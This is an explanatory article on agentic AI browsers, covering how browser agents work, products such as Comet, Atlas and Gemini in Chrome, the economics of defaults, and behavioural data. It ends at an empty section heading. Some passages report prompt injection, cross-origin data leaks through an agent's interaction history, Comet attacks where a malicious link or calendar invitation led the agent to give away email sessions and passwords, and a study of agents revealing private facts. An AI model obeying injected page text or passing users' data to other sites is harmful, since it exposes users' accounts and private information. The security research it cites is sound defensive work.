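# Why AI developers want to own the browser, and what it means for oversight

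## What a browser does, and how an AI agent works inside one

A web browser is the program people use to open websites. Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox are the best known. An agentic browser has a built-in AI agent that can navigate pages, fill in forms and complete tasks for the user. Perplexity, a company that runs an AI search engine, released an agentic browser called Comet in July 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with Atlas in October 2025. Microsoft and Google added agents to their existing browsers, Edge and Chrome.

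People usually explain this interest in browsers by pointing to distribution (getting a product in front of users), behavioural data (records of what people view, search for, click, buy and type, and in what order) and control over what an agent can do. The agent developer is the company that makes and runs the AI model and the agent. The browser owner is the company that builds and updates the browser and decides what software may do inside it. Perplexity is both in Comet, but many agents work in a browser that someone else owns.

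### Pages, cookies and sessions

When a user clicks a link, the browser sends a request to the server, the computer that hosts the site. The request includes a user-agent string, which identifies the visiting software. The server sends back HTML, which describes the page's text, buttons and form fields, along with style rules and usually some scripts (small programs that run inside the page). The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM), draws the result on the screen and runs the scripts. Clicking "Send" or "Buy" typically triggers another request.

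Nothing in the basic protocol ties one request to the next, so sites link them with cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores for them. After a user signs in, the site usually sets a cookie containing a long random identifier. The browser attaches that cookie to every later request to the site, and the server looks up the identifier and treats the request as coming from the user's account. This is called a logged-in session, and it lasts until the cookie expires or the user signs out, which can take weeks. Most browsers also store passwords and fill them in when a session has run out.

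An agent that clicks a button in the user's browser sends the same request, with the same cookie, as the user's own click would, so it never needs to know the password. *Copilot Cowork browser use* (Nopanen, 2026) describes how Cowork, Microsoft's AI agent for office work, opens a hidden tab in Edge and works there with the user's own sign-ins, while the user stays in the chat and follows progress in a side panel. A signed-in session commonly gives access to email, calendars, shop accounts and a good deal of office software, though some sites ask for the password again, or for a code from the user's phone, before a payment or a change of address.

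A browser has to keep open sites apart, or a script on a games page could read the user's email in the next tab. The main barrier is the same-origin policy. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin by three parts of a page's address: the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number. The browser labels each script with the origin of the page it runs on, and each piece of page data with the origin it came from. A script may read the data only if all three parts of the two labels match. Two pages in the same folder of one site pass this test, but the http and https versions of a single page fail it, as do versions with and without "www" in the host name. The policy covers only automated transfers, so a user can still copy an order number from one tab and paste it into another.

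### The agent's cycle

Google's agent in Chrome is called auto browse. Jacob Bank, a vice-president of product at Google, says he used it to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages for his daughter (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). An agent does a job like that in a loop.

The user first types a task, often into a panel beside the page. The agent's software adds the developer's standing instructions and a list of actions the model can take, such as clicking, typing, scrolling and going to an address. The agent's action surface is everything it can click, type into, submit or change, together with the associated permissions.

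Next the software captures the current page in a form that a model can process. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) compares several ways to do this, drawing on his experience running FillApp, a company that makes such an agent. A screenshot shows the page much as a person sees it, but the model then has to work out exactly where to click. In October 2025 Vardanyan tried Atlas, which seemed to him to work from screenshots, on calendar widgets where each day was a square 24 pixels wide. It often missed the right day and sometimes needed several minutes to select one date. Models have improved since, so this problem may no longer occur.

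The software can also send the page's code, but this quickly becomes unwieldy. One text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML. Browsers already keep a much shorter description of each page for the screen readers that blind people use. This description, called the accessibility tree, lists headings, buttons and fields with their labels and leaves out the decoration. It reduces the weight field to two entries, a heading with the reference number 38 and a text box with the number 39. The tree can miss things, because many sites don't label their buttons properly and programs like Google Sheets and Figma draw most of their contents as a single picture with no separate elements to list. Vardanyan's agent therefore combines the tree with occasional screenshots. He reports that it completed about 85% of the 53 challenges in WebGames, a set of test tasks on which people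 score 95.7%. He was testing his own product, but his reasons for combining the tree with screenshots follow from how pages work.

The software then sends the captured page, the task and a record of earlier steps to the model, which normally runs on the agent developer's servers. The model returns an action, such as typing a given text into element 39 to fill in the weight field. The browser finds that element and enters the text, and the page responds much as it would to a keyboard. The software captures the changed page and the loop starts again. It stops when the model marks the task complete, when the user steps in, or when the next action needs approval. Auto browse, for example, prompts the user to confirm certain sensitive actions (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*).

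This loop is part of why these agents are clumsy. The model sees a page as a series of snapshots, so it can miss an animation, a brief error message or a button that moves before the model responds. Each step also requires a round trip to the server. On a long task, developers either keep every earlier snapshot in the record, which is slow and expensive, or compress the record and risk losing something the agent needs later.

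That record, which Wang and colleagues call the interaction history, also weakens the separation between sites. An agent may read a card number on one site, keep it in its history and type it into a form on another. The same-origin policy does not block this because no script has read across origins. Data can leak this way without an attacker. Suppose a page displays part of another site inside a frame, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page in a text box. If the agent summarises everything visible, it puts the framed site's data into the outer site's form. An attacker can also cause a leak by prompt injection, which means placing text in a page or message that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user.

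Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers and six models and found such transfers both with and without an attack. Their results show that the old barrier does not stop an agent. But they mostly used synthetic pages rather than live sites and real users' data, so the results don't show how often people lose data this way in practice.

### Five forms, by owner and location

The cycle is much the same in every product, but products may differ in which company owns the browser and where it runs.

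Comet is a browser that runs on the user's computer or phone, and Perplexity develops both the browser and the agent inside it. Users have to install Comet and, if they plan to use it daily, move their bookmarks and sign-ins across. Atlas was the same kind of browser until OpenAI shut it down in August 2026.

Google added its Gemini agent to Chrome, so Chrome users didn't have to switch browsers, and the agent works where their sessions and saved passwords already are. Microsoft did the same with Edge. In October 2025 it offered the agent, then named Copilot Actions, as a free preview in the United States, according to Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025). Seven months later, the agent had become Browse with Copilot and was available only to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States, according to a footnote in Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile*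 (2026).

An agent developer without a browser can write an extension, an add-on that runs inside someone else's browser with the powers that the browser owner grants. One example is Claude for Chrome, from the AI company Anthropic, which Vardanyan describes as bringing Claude's ability to click, type and navigate into the user's existing sessions. OpenAI also has a Chrome extension. Since an update in July 2026, users can let it read the page they are viewing and start longer tasks from it. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) calls the extension a direct competitor to Gemini in Chrome.

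The same article covers browsers built into chat or coding apps. OpenAI's redesigned ChatGPT desktop app combines the chatbot, the coding agent Codex and a general work agent with a built-in browser that opens from a button or keyboard shortcut. Microsoft began testing a similar built-in browser in its Copilot app for Windows, as Endicott (2026) reported in *Copilot on Windows 11 is getting its own built-in browser*. According to Topedia Blog's *In-app browsing in the new Copilot desktop app will be enabled* (2026), Microsoft will turn on in-app browsing by default in the new Copilot app from January 2027, and administrators who want links to open in the usual browser will have to disable it. These apps generally keep their own cookies, so users may need to sign in to sites again.

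A cloud browser runs on the agent developer's servers instead of the user's computer. Google's research prototype Project Mariner began as a Chrome extension in December 2024, later ran on virtual machines in the cloud, and ended in May 2026. Companies such as Browserbase rent remote browsers to developers who do not want to run their own. A cloud browser starts with none of the user's sessions, so the user has to sign in inside it or hand over credentials. The resulting cookies are stored on a company's machine.

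The word "cloud" is ambiguous here. Agents in all these forms usually rely on a model in a data centre, but a cloud browser also keeps the open pages and cookies there. McNeal calls auto browse "cloud-based", which could refer to the model alone.

Some products fit more than one of these categories. Cowork takes instructions in a chat app and carries them out in Edge. Since November 2026 it has also worked from a sidebar in Edge for Business, Microsoft's browser for companies, as the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *微软Edge浏览器彻底变身！微软把AI深度融入* (2026). Microsoft is also previewing a feature in Edge for Business that lets a company allow other providers' agents to work in a separate Edge window, under the company's existing identity and security rules and without being ordinary extensions. Browser ownership largely determines what an agent's developer can change itself and what it has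 to ask the browser's owner for.

### Chromium

The AI browsers Comet, Atlas and The Browser Company's Dia are built on Chromium, the open-source project led by Google that also underlies Chrome and Edge. Chromium includes Blink, the engine that draws pages, and V8, which runs their scripts. Anyone may copy the code, change it and release the result under another name.

The reasons for building on Chromium are mostly practical. A browser engine has to display decades' worth of websites correctly and withstand attacks from any of them, and writing one from scratch takes years. Microsoft gave up its own engine and moved Edge to Chromium in January 2020. A newcomer that builds on Chromium also gets its sandbox, which confines a page's code so that a malicious site cannot easily reach the rest of the computer, and its site isolation, which keeps different sites in separate processes. Pages work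 because web developers already test them in Chrome, and Chrome extensions can often run with little or no change. The newcomer can then spend its effort on the agent and the panel beside the page.

A company that uses Chromium's code does not have to keep Google's services. The Browser Company switched off several Chromium features in Dia that connect to Google accounts or report usage figures to Google. The company still relies on the Chromium project for security fixes and for much of the engine's direction. Firefox and Safari have their own engines, but few new AI browsers do.

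### The main products

In October 2025, MacRumors' *Microsoft Edge 'Copilot Mode' Brings More AI to Your Browser Tabs* (2025) listed Comet, Dia, Atlas and Neon as competitors. Neon is made by Opera, a Norwegian browser company. Microsoft had started testing Copilot Mode, its set of AI features for Edge, that July, according to Engadget's *Microsoft is retiring Copilot Mode on Edge*. The last column of the table below gives each product's most recent dated status, which is from late 2025 for Opera Neon and Claude's extension.

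| Product | Company | Form | First appeared | Latest dated status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Perplexity | Developer's own browser | July 2025 | Free since October 2025; reached Android in November 2025 and iPhone in March 2026 |
| Atlas | OpenAI | Developer's own browser | October 2025, macOS only | OpenAI closed it on 9 August 2026 and moved its functions to the ChatGPT app and a Chrome extension |
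| Dia | The Browser Company, part of Atlassian since October 2025 | Developer's own browser | June 2025 (beta) | Available without an invitation since October 2025, on Macs with Apple's own chips and macOS 14 or later; still macOS only in March 2026 |
| Edge Copilot Mode | Microsoft | Established browser with its owner's agent | July 2025 (test) | Microsoft retired the mode on 13 May 2026; the agent continues as Browse with Copilot |
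| Opera Neon | Opera | Browser company's own AI browser | 2025 | Among the new AI browsers that MacRumors named in October 2025 |
| Gemini in Chrome | Google | Established browser with its owner's agent | May 2025, for paying subscribers in the US; auto browse in 2026 | Auto browse open to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers and, as McNeal reported on 4 December 2026, to AI Plus subscribers in the US and India |
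| Claude for Chrome | Anthropic | Extension in someone else's browser | 2025 | In use in November 2025, when Vardanyan described it |

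## Distribution: the power of defaults, and whether users switch browsers

A default is the service a product uses unless the user chooses another. When someone types a question into the address bar of Safari on a new iPhone, Safari sends it to Google, and Google pays Apple a share of what it earns from the ads beside the results. An AI developer would like its assistant to hold that kind of position. The argument for getting there by owning a browser goes like this:

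1. People start online tasks in a browser.
2. Most people keep the browser's default.
3. A company without a browser has to rent the default from a company that has one, and the rent is high.
4. So an AI developer should own a browser.

A company that builds a browser controls the default only for people who use that browser, and almost nobody uses a new browser at launch. The argument therefore also depends on users leaving the browser they already have. Most of the evidence about defaults comes from search engines, which have competed for default placement for about twenty years. The evidence about switching comes from browser market shares and the short life of Atlas.

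### Defaults in the Google search case

In 2020 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google under antitrust law. After a trial in 2023, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. The trial put contracts, internal forecasts and sworn testimony on the record, so it is a much better source on defaults than opinion surveys.

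Mehta found that users entered about half of all US searches where a contract made Google the default, such as in Safari's address bar or the search box on an Android phone's home screen. Roughly another 20% came from Chrome that users had downloaded themselves. These figures support the claim that people start in a browser, although the Android search box is not part of one.

The claim is weaker for AI assistants. EMARKETER's *Agentic AI browsers face a towering barrier to entry* cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that people with ChatGPT on their phones open the app 7.8 times a day, more often than people open the top browsers and search engines. People on phones evidently don't need a browser to reach an assistant, but they may still need one when they want the assistant to act on a website where they have an account.

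Many Windows users replaced the default browser, but those who kept it mostly kept its search engine too. New Windows computers come with Edge, which uses Microsoft's Bing for searches. Mehta found that Bing handled about 80% of searches in Edge. Across all Windows computers, however, Google had 80%, in large part because so many people had downloaded Chrome. The Edge figure probably overstates the default's effect, since some people like Bing and those who strongly prefer Google have a reason to leave Edge for Chrome.

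In 2020 Google projected that it would lose between 60% and 80% of its searches on Apple's mobile devices if Apple made another search engine the default. Nobody has tested this forecast, but Google was using it to decide how much being the default was worth.

Google spent $26.3 billion on default positions in 2021, when its search advertising brought in $146 billion worldwide, so it paid about 18 cents of every dollar to the companies that supplied the searches. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Under the two companies' first agreement, in 2002, Apple licensed Google's search and made it available in Safari, according to Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee’s Initial Principal Brief* (2026), the opening document in its appeal. That agreement did not guarantee Google default status or give Apple a share of revenue. In 2005, the companies agreed to make Google the default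 in exchange for a revenue share. Their current contract dates from 2016 and runs through 2026.

Because Google pays Apple a percentage of revenue rather than a fixed fee, a newcomer can make a rival offer without having $20 billion up front. But it needs to earn enough from each user that a percentage of its revenue is worth more to Apple than a percentage of Google's.

### Google's reply

Google argues in its brief that Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, picked it because it had the best search engine and would earn them the most money. Several of Mehta's findings support this. Microsoft had offered Apple 100% of the advertising revenue from searches if Apple made Bing the default in Safari. Apple still expected to earn less than it did from Google, because many users would abandon Bing and Bing made less money from the searches that remained. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who testified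 about the negotiations, said no price Microsoft could offer would change this.

Firefox came closer to a real test in 2014, when Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine. Search volumes fell as users returned to Google, and Yahoo responded by showing more ads, which made the results worse. After three years Mozilla went back to Google. It has since tested other search engines, and a substantial number of users stopped using them within days. Mozilla concluded that switching to Bing would make it miss its revenue targets.

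Google also points out that users can change the search engine in the settings of every major browser, and that "Google.com" is among the most popular queries on Bing.

The brief was written by advocates, who selected findings that help their client, but the Firefox episode is still hard to dismiss, and it is consistent with the figures for Edge. People seem to keep a default when the service is good enough for them and switch when they find it clearly worse. Firefox users had also chosen to install a browser that comes with very few computers, so they may be more willing than Safari users to change a setting.

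If nearly everyone would have used Google anyway, as the company argues, it got little for the $26.3 billion it paid to be the default. Google can answer that browser makers will sell the default to somebody, and that it had to match what they could earn elsewhere. But this answer implies that losing the default would have hurt the company. Quality and defaults both matter, and a default helps an assistant that is about as good as its competitors more than one that people dislike.

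### A worked example

Suppose a browser has 100 million users, and each person who uses an AI assistant in it is worth $10 a year to the assistant's developer. If the browser makes one assistant the default, 60% of the users will use it. Without the default, 20% would seek it out unaided. The default is then worth:

100 million × $10 × (60% − 20%) = $400 million a year

These numbers are invented, but the drop from 60% to 20% is a loss of two thirds, within the range Google projected for Apple's devices.

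The $400 million is also the most that the developer should pay to rent the default position. If two equally good assistants compete for it, the browser owner can push the price close to that amount, leaving the winner little better off than it would have been without the default. Owning the browser is appealing because the developer could keep the whole sum.

A weaker assistant is in a worse position, for the reason Apple gave about Bing. If only 30% of users would stay with it as the default, and it earns $6 from each of them, its total revenue from the browser would be $180 million. The better assistant would earn $600 million as the default and could offer a third of that, or $200 million, so the weaker one would lose the auction even if it offered all its revenue from the browser.

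Now suppose a developer launches its own browser and 1% of the 100 million users move to it. If the same percentages hold among these 1 million people, 600,000 will use the assistant, but 200,000 of them would have used it anyway. The gain is 400,000 × $10, or $4 million a year. If engineers, security updates and marketing cost $40 million a year, the browser needs 10% of the users to break even.

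Even the $4 million may be too high, because the people most likely to install a browser from OpenAI already use ChatGPT. If 80% of those who switch were using the assistant before and 90% use it afterwards, the browser has added only 100,000 users and $1 million. The browser might also make existing users more valuable, for example if they subscribe to use the agent, which would raise the figure. Even so, the default is worth far more to a company whose browser people already have than to one that must first persuade them to install it.

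### The attempts to buy Chrome

A company that bought an established browser would not have to persuade that browser's users to switch. After winning on liability, the Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, and in April 2025 it called Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, as a witness. A lawyer asked whether OpenAI would want to buy Chrome. "Yes, we would, as would many other parties," Turley replied, as quoted in The Irish Times' *OpenAI would buy Google’s Chrome browser, ChatGPT chief says* (2025). Fortune linked this interest to OpenAI's difficulty getting its search product in front of people.

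Turley was answering a hypothetical question and named no price. Google planned to appeal the monopoly ruling and had not offered Chrome for sale, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial* (2025) noted.

In August 2025, a month after releasing Comet, Perplexity went further and made an unsolicited $34.5 billion offer for Chrome, although investors had valued Perplexity itself at only about $18 billion. It said investment funds would finance the deal. The research firm Forrester described the offer as facetious in *Don’t Call It A Browser War*.

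The price is more reasonable than the bidder's size suggests. Chrome has more than 3 billion users. In the worked example, control of the default adds $4 a year per browser user, which for Chrome would come to at least $12 billion a year and pay back the price in about three years. That assumes the users stay. Many of them have Chrome because phone makers agree to preload it, along with the Google search box, in return for a free license to Google's Android apps. A new owner without those agreements might have to pay for the same placement, which is the kind of payment that owning a browser was supposed to avoid.

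In September 2025, Judge Mehta decided not to force Google to sell Chrome. OpenAI launched its own browser, Atlas, seven weeks later. It must have started work on Atlas well before the ruling, so the ruling cannot have been its original reason for building a browser. But because OpenAI could not buy Chrome, it had to win users one by one.

### How many people have switched

Cloudflare carries traffic for about 25 million websites and other internet services, and it publishes one of the few direct measurements of browser use. It counts the requests browsers send to sites on its network. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) compiled Cloudflare's figures for July to September 2026, leaving out traffic Cloudflare thought came from bots. Chrome had 68.6% of requests, followed by Safari with 17.8%, Edge with 6.9% and Firefox with 3.7%. Everything outside the six largest browsers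 came to about 0.2%.

StatCounter, another tracker, gives Chrome a somewhat higher share. EMARKETER quotes its October figure of 73.2%.

Cloudflare's method can't identify AI browsers, so its data don't show that their share is below 0.2%. *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* says Cloudflare identifies browsers by matching their user-agent strings, and newer labels called client hints, against a list of known browsers. The list includes Puffin, Whale and Hola, but not Atlas or Comet. HUMAN Security, a bot-detection firm, found that the user-agent strings and client hints of both Atlas and Comet were practically the same as Chrome's. *Detecting Chrome vs Chromium-Based Browsers in Extensions (Comet, Atlas, etc)* (Tamar Y, 2026) describes the same problem for a developer who wanted an extension to behave differently in Comet and Atlas but could not tell them from Chrome. Cloudflare therefore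 almost certainly counts Atlas and Comet users as Chrome users, though this is an inference from its method.

Lesiv (2026), writing for the analytics company Stape, puts all AI browsers together below 3% of global usage in November 2026. She cites data from BrowserStack, which sells browser testing, and warns that the true number may be higher because of the shared user-agent string. The figure is second-hand and gives only an upper limit, so the share could also be only a few users in a thousand.

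Cloudflare's totals put some limit on how many people could have switched. If large numbers had left Edge, Safari or Firefox for Atlas or Comet, Chrome's apparent share on desktop computers should have risen. It rose by only 0.17 percentage points between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, a period that covers the whole life of Atlas. Moves from Chrome to Comet would not show up in these numbers.

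Macs are a possible exception. Chrome's share of Mac traffic rose from 54.5% to 58.2% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while Safari's fell from 39.6% to 35.2%. TechnologyChecker reads this as a gain for Chrome. Some of that gain could come from Atlas, Comet and Dia, which all ran on Macs, but there is no way to separate them from Chrome in the data.

The same source breaks the figures down by operating system, which shows how often people replace the browser that comes with a device. The table covers the four weeks ending 5 August 2026.

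| Operating system | Browser that comes with it | Its share | Chrome's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Edge | 19.5% | 68.9% |
| macOS | Safari | 35.5% | 57.9% |
| iOS (iPhone) | Safari | 74.4% | 25.1% |
| Android | Usually Chrome | 93.2% | 93.2% |

Most people have replaced the browser that came with their computer, but they mostly keep the one that came with their phone. TechnologyChecker attributes Safari's dominance on the iPhone to Apple's control of the platform. Safari is the default, and for years Apple required every iPhone browser to use Safari's engine, so rivals could change little beyond the controls around the page. A phone's browser also matters less to people who do most things in apps. Whatever the causes, an AI developer has a better chance of winning browser users on computers than on phones.

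Google released Chrome in 2008, when Internet Explorer came with every Windows computer. Weintraub (2010), in *Chrome closes in on 10% share (and new version 8 launched)*, reported that Chrome had nearly doubled its share that year, at the expense of Internet Explorer and Firefox. So people will switch browsers in very large numbers, but Chrome took more than two years to get near 10%, even though Google could advertise it on its search page.

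### What happened to Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025. It ran only on Macs. OpenAI said versions for Windows, iPhone and Android were coming soon, but they never appeared. Anyone with a suitable Mac could use the browser, but only paying subscribers could use the agent.

The launch worried investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren’t Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025). Bloomberg's reporters then tried the new browsers for a month and found occasional bugs in several, including Atlas and Comet. The browsers also had trouble with some requests that looked simple. By December, Bloomberg concluded that the new browsers were far from making Chrome obsolete.

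OpenAI also made concessions to people's habits. In November 2025 it let Atlas users set Google as their default search engine, and in January 2026 it added a mode that switched between ChatGPT's answers and Google's results depending on the query. A company that builds a browser to control the default has little reason to offer these options unless many of its users want Google, as Firefox's users had.

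In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would fold Atlas into a combined desktop app. On 9 July it said Atlas would close, and the browser stopped working on 9 August, 292 days after its launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to that app and to the Chrome extension.

This notice also shows what changing browsers involves. Users had about 30 days to export their bookmarks and import them into another browser. Their history would not transfer automatically, and their open tabs might not either. Active sessions could not simply be carried over to Chrome, so users could expect to sign in to their sites again. Moving to Atlas had been easier because it could import data from other browsers, but users still had to learn a new program and trust it with their accounts.

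The closure of Atlas is weaker evidence against the claim that users will switch than it first seems. Most people could not have switched to Atlas, because they had a Windows computer or browsed on a phone. The Macs it did run on were favourable in one way, since more than half of their traffic already came from Chrome rather than the default, Safari. But to win over those Chrome users, Atlas had to be better than the browser they had chosen as well as the default.

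If the agent often failed at simple tasks, that alone could also explain why people went back to Chrome, and a more reliable agent might have kept them. EMARKETER points instead to a lack of demand, citing a survey in which nearly 70% of US adults had no interest in AI shopping assistants. That survey is from September 2024, a year before Atlas existed, and people were judging something few had tried.

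OpenAI's notice gives no figure for how many people used Atlas, so we can infer little about what Mac users thought of the browser from OpenAI's decision to close it.

### Comet's position

Comet has had a broader trial than Atlas. Perplexity at first limited it to subscribers paying $200 a month, but by March 2026 it was free and ran on phones as well as computers. The iPhone version reached third place in Apple's US App Store, according to Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026).

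Comet did not keep that momentum. Within days, security researchers at Zenity Labs and LayerX publicised attacks in which a malicious link or calendar invitation could make Comet's agent give away email sessions and passwords. In the same month, a US court ordered Perplexity to turn off automated purchases on Amazon. Clubic says that Comet's growth among ordinary consumers never recovered, and that Dia has narrowed its focus to business customers.

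The French site's description of Comet as "at a standstill" is a journalist's judgement with no user numbers behind it. The App Store ranking is also weak evidence of success, because it reflects recent downloads, and someone who installs a browser to try it may keep opening every link in Safari. The ranking does show that a free AI browser can get many people to download it.

Perplexity also had fewer existing users to move to its browser than OpenAI did. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78 to 54 in one year* puts Perplexity's share of visits to chatbot websites below 2%, based on data from the analytics firm Similarweb. With so small a share, most people who come for the browser could be new to Perplexity's assistant. The same browser is therefore a better bet for Perplexity than for OpenAI, provided Perplexity can pay to maintain it.

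### Two readings of the closure

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* treats Atlas as a failed attempt to gain distribution. The browser looked like an attack on Chrome when it launched, and by closing it, OpenAI lost its means of drawing users away from Google. The article lists Atlas with ChatGPT's plugins and the video model Sora among the products that OpenAI has dropped or that did not do very well.

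Engadget disagrees, arguing that OpenAI split Atlas into two products but kept its purpose. It quotes James Sun of OpenAI, who wrote that the new browsing features "were built on what we learned from Atlas users". It also endorses TechCrunch writer Rebecca Bellan's description of the browser as "a feature, not the destination".

The timing favours Engadget's account, since OpenAI announced the combined app in March, four months before it gave a closing date for Atlas. Against that account, Fidji Simo, then an OpenAI executive, told employees that same month to avoid "side quests". It would also have been strange for OpenAI to close a browser with a large and growing following, whatever its plans for the app. One would expect the company to make a statement like Sun's in either case.

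Part of the disagreement comes from treating distribution as a single aim. OpenAI still wants people to have ChatGPT in front of them while they browse, and the extension does that inside the browser they already use. But OpenAI gave up the default position. A Chrome user has to find and install the extension, while Gemini is already there. In terms of the worked example, OpenAI now depends on the 20% who would choose its assistant without a default, and Google has a chance to win the rest.

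That may be a reasonable trade for a company that already has so many users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and 1.2 billion by 29 September, seven weeks after Atlas closed, according to OpenAI figures in TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). A browser that ran only on Macs can't have contributed much to that growth. OpenAI may have found that maintaining a browser was an expensive way to reach people who were already coming to ChatGPT.

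But ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from about three quarters in May 2025 to about half by April 2026, while Gemini's rose to about 30%. The Decoder thinks Google is almost certainly steering people to Gemini through Android and its search engine. If so, defaults are working for AI assistants much as they did for search. We can't tell from these figures alone, because they leave out apps and because Gemini itself improved during that year. ChatGPT could also still have been gaining users every month, since the market was growing fast.

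The desktop app is OpenAI's remaining attempt to have a default of its own. With Atlas, OpenAI asked people to switch to a browser with ChatGPT built in. The app instead offers a browser to people who come for ChatGPT, so they can try it without giving up Chrome. But most of their bookmarks, passwords and logged-in sessions are still in Chrome. For tasks that depend on those, the extension is easier to use, and Google decides what Chrome extensions may do.

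## Behavioural data: what a browser reveals and what it is worth

Before releasing its Comet browser, Perplexity gave another reason for building one. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, told the TBPN podcast in 2025 that "we want to get data even outside the app to better understand you", according to Engadget's *Perplexity is building a browser in part to collect customer data*. He planned to use the data to build better user profiles, and perhaps to show ads in Perplexity's Discover feed. heise online's *Perplexity wants to know more about you than Google* reported that he also thought people's prompts don't reveal much about them, because they so often use AI for work.

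His argument depends on three assumptions: that a browser has access to much more data than a chat service, that its maker can collect and use that data, and that the results are worth the cost. The last two need checking separately for each use, because data that helps a company recommend a hotel may not help it teach an agent to book one.

### One flight booking

Suppose Ana, who lives in Madrid, is going to a wedding in Lisbon. She asks a chatbot which airlines fly there on Friday evenings and whether a suit bag counts as hand luggage. The chat service receives her two questions, account details and rough location. Its operator can guess that she is planning a trip, but won't find out whether she went.

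She does the rest in her browser. She compares three airlines, picks a €120 flight and reaches the seat map, then leaves when a bag fee raises the price to €165. She checks her bank balance in another tab. The next morning she signs in to a different airline, enters her passport number and pays €150. The browser handles all of this, including the order of her clicks, the price that made her leave and the pages she can see only when logged in.

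But Ana's browser runs on her own computer, so the company that made it learns about these pages only if the browser sends data back. An agent has to send a lot back, because the model that reads each page usually runs on the developer's servers. The developer also gets Ana's request, so it can tell what the clicks were for.

| Party | What it learns if Ana books by hand | What an agent adds |
|---|---|---|
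| Chat service | Her two questions | Nothing, unless the same company runs the agent |
| Browser owner | Whatever the browser sends back, which could be nothing or every address she visits | Page contents, if it also runs the agent |
| Agent developer | Nothing | Her request, the pages the agent reads and the actions it takes |
| Airline she abandoned | Her dates, the fare and the step where she stopped | Any personal details the agent volunteers |
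| Airline she chose | Her name, passport number, payment and past trips with it | Hints from choices the agent bases on other sites |
| Ad companies with tracking code on the airlines' pages | Her visits to several travel sites, if they recognise her browser | More or less than before, depending on whether the agent accepts or blocks tracking |

An agent can reveal private information in ways that are easy to overlook. If it has read an email about Ana's pregnancy and then opens an airline's rules for pregnant passengers, the airline can guess that she is pregnant. *AgentTell* (2026) measured such leaks by having an agent come across a private fact on one site and then visit a second site, whose access log recorded its actions. The researchers used only this log to score how much the agent revealed. Some tasks couldn't be completed without using the private fact, so better design would not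 prevent every leak.

### Personal context for answers

When Ana asks what to pack, the assistant's software can look up stored facts about Lisbon, the dates and the wedding and add them to the model's input, without changing the model itself. Ana types less and gets a more useful answer, so she has more reason to keep using or paying for the assistant. A competitor without her history would have to ask her for these details first.

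The Polsky Center (2025), an entrepreneurship centre at the University of Chicago, reported that Srinivas sees context as the next leap for AI once AI is accurate. By context he means understanding what users are doing in real time.

Atlas had a feature called browser memories. OpenAI's help page on data controls, *ChatGPT Atlas*, gives examples of what the feature might remember, such as that a user is researching a trip to Big Sur or regularly looks at two tea shops. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025) noted that these memories could help the browser work out when someone needs to reorder household supplies. These descriptions show that OpenAI built the feature, but not that it made ChatGPT's answers much better.

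A browser can also give an AI assistant context by letting it consult the browsing history when the user asks a question, without sending a running record to the browser's maker. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* describes an assistant in Firefox that can answer questions such as what was in a recipe the user saw yesterday. A small model on the user's device first classifies the query as a chat or a search. For a chat, the assistant may check page titles and addresses in the history, reopen the relevant pages in the background and add their content to the prompt.

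### Advertising profiles

Advertisers pay more to reach people who are about to buy. Suppose a hotel in Lisbon earns $40 from each booking. Among random web users who see its ad, 0.10% book a room, but 0.08% would have booked without it. Showing the ad to one person is therefore worth 0.02% × $40, or 0.8 cents. Among people who have just bought a flight to Lisbon, 2% book after seeing the ad, and 1.5% would have booked without it. Showing the ad to one of them is worth 0.5% × $40, or 20 cents, which is 25 times as much.

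The numbers are invented, but they show why Ana's flight purchase is valuable to an ad seller. Her browser could also detect whether she later reached the hotel's confirmation page, which would help the seller prove that the ad worked.

OpenAI now has a strong interest in this kind of data. The Keyword describes an arrangement in which advertisers send OpenAI data about their sales, and OpenAI passes limited user identifiers to its ad partners. It also cites an Adweek report that OpenAI is aiming for about $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. None of this establishes that OpenAI uses browsing data for ads. In the Chrome Web Store listing for its *ChatGPT* extension, OpenAI declares that it does not use the data for purposes unrelated to the extension's core functionality.

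It is also unclear whether Perplexity carried out Srinivas's plan. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Perplexity's privacy notice of July 2026 rules out selling personal data or sending users' queries to advertisers. An automated assessment by Terms.Law from the same month found that Perplexity shares data with advertising partners for targeted ads. Both can be true if Perplexity shares identifiers or records of visits but not queries. Neither summary shows that Perplexity bases ads on what people do in Comet.

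Google already has an advertising business that could use this data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as updated in August 2026, says the company does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if that changes. But if Ana has Gemini add a suitcase to her Google shopping cart, Google saves the cart and order in Google Wallet and may use them for ads, depending on her settings.

### Recordings for training agents

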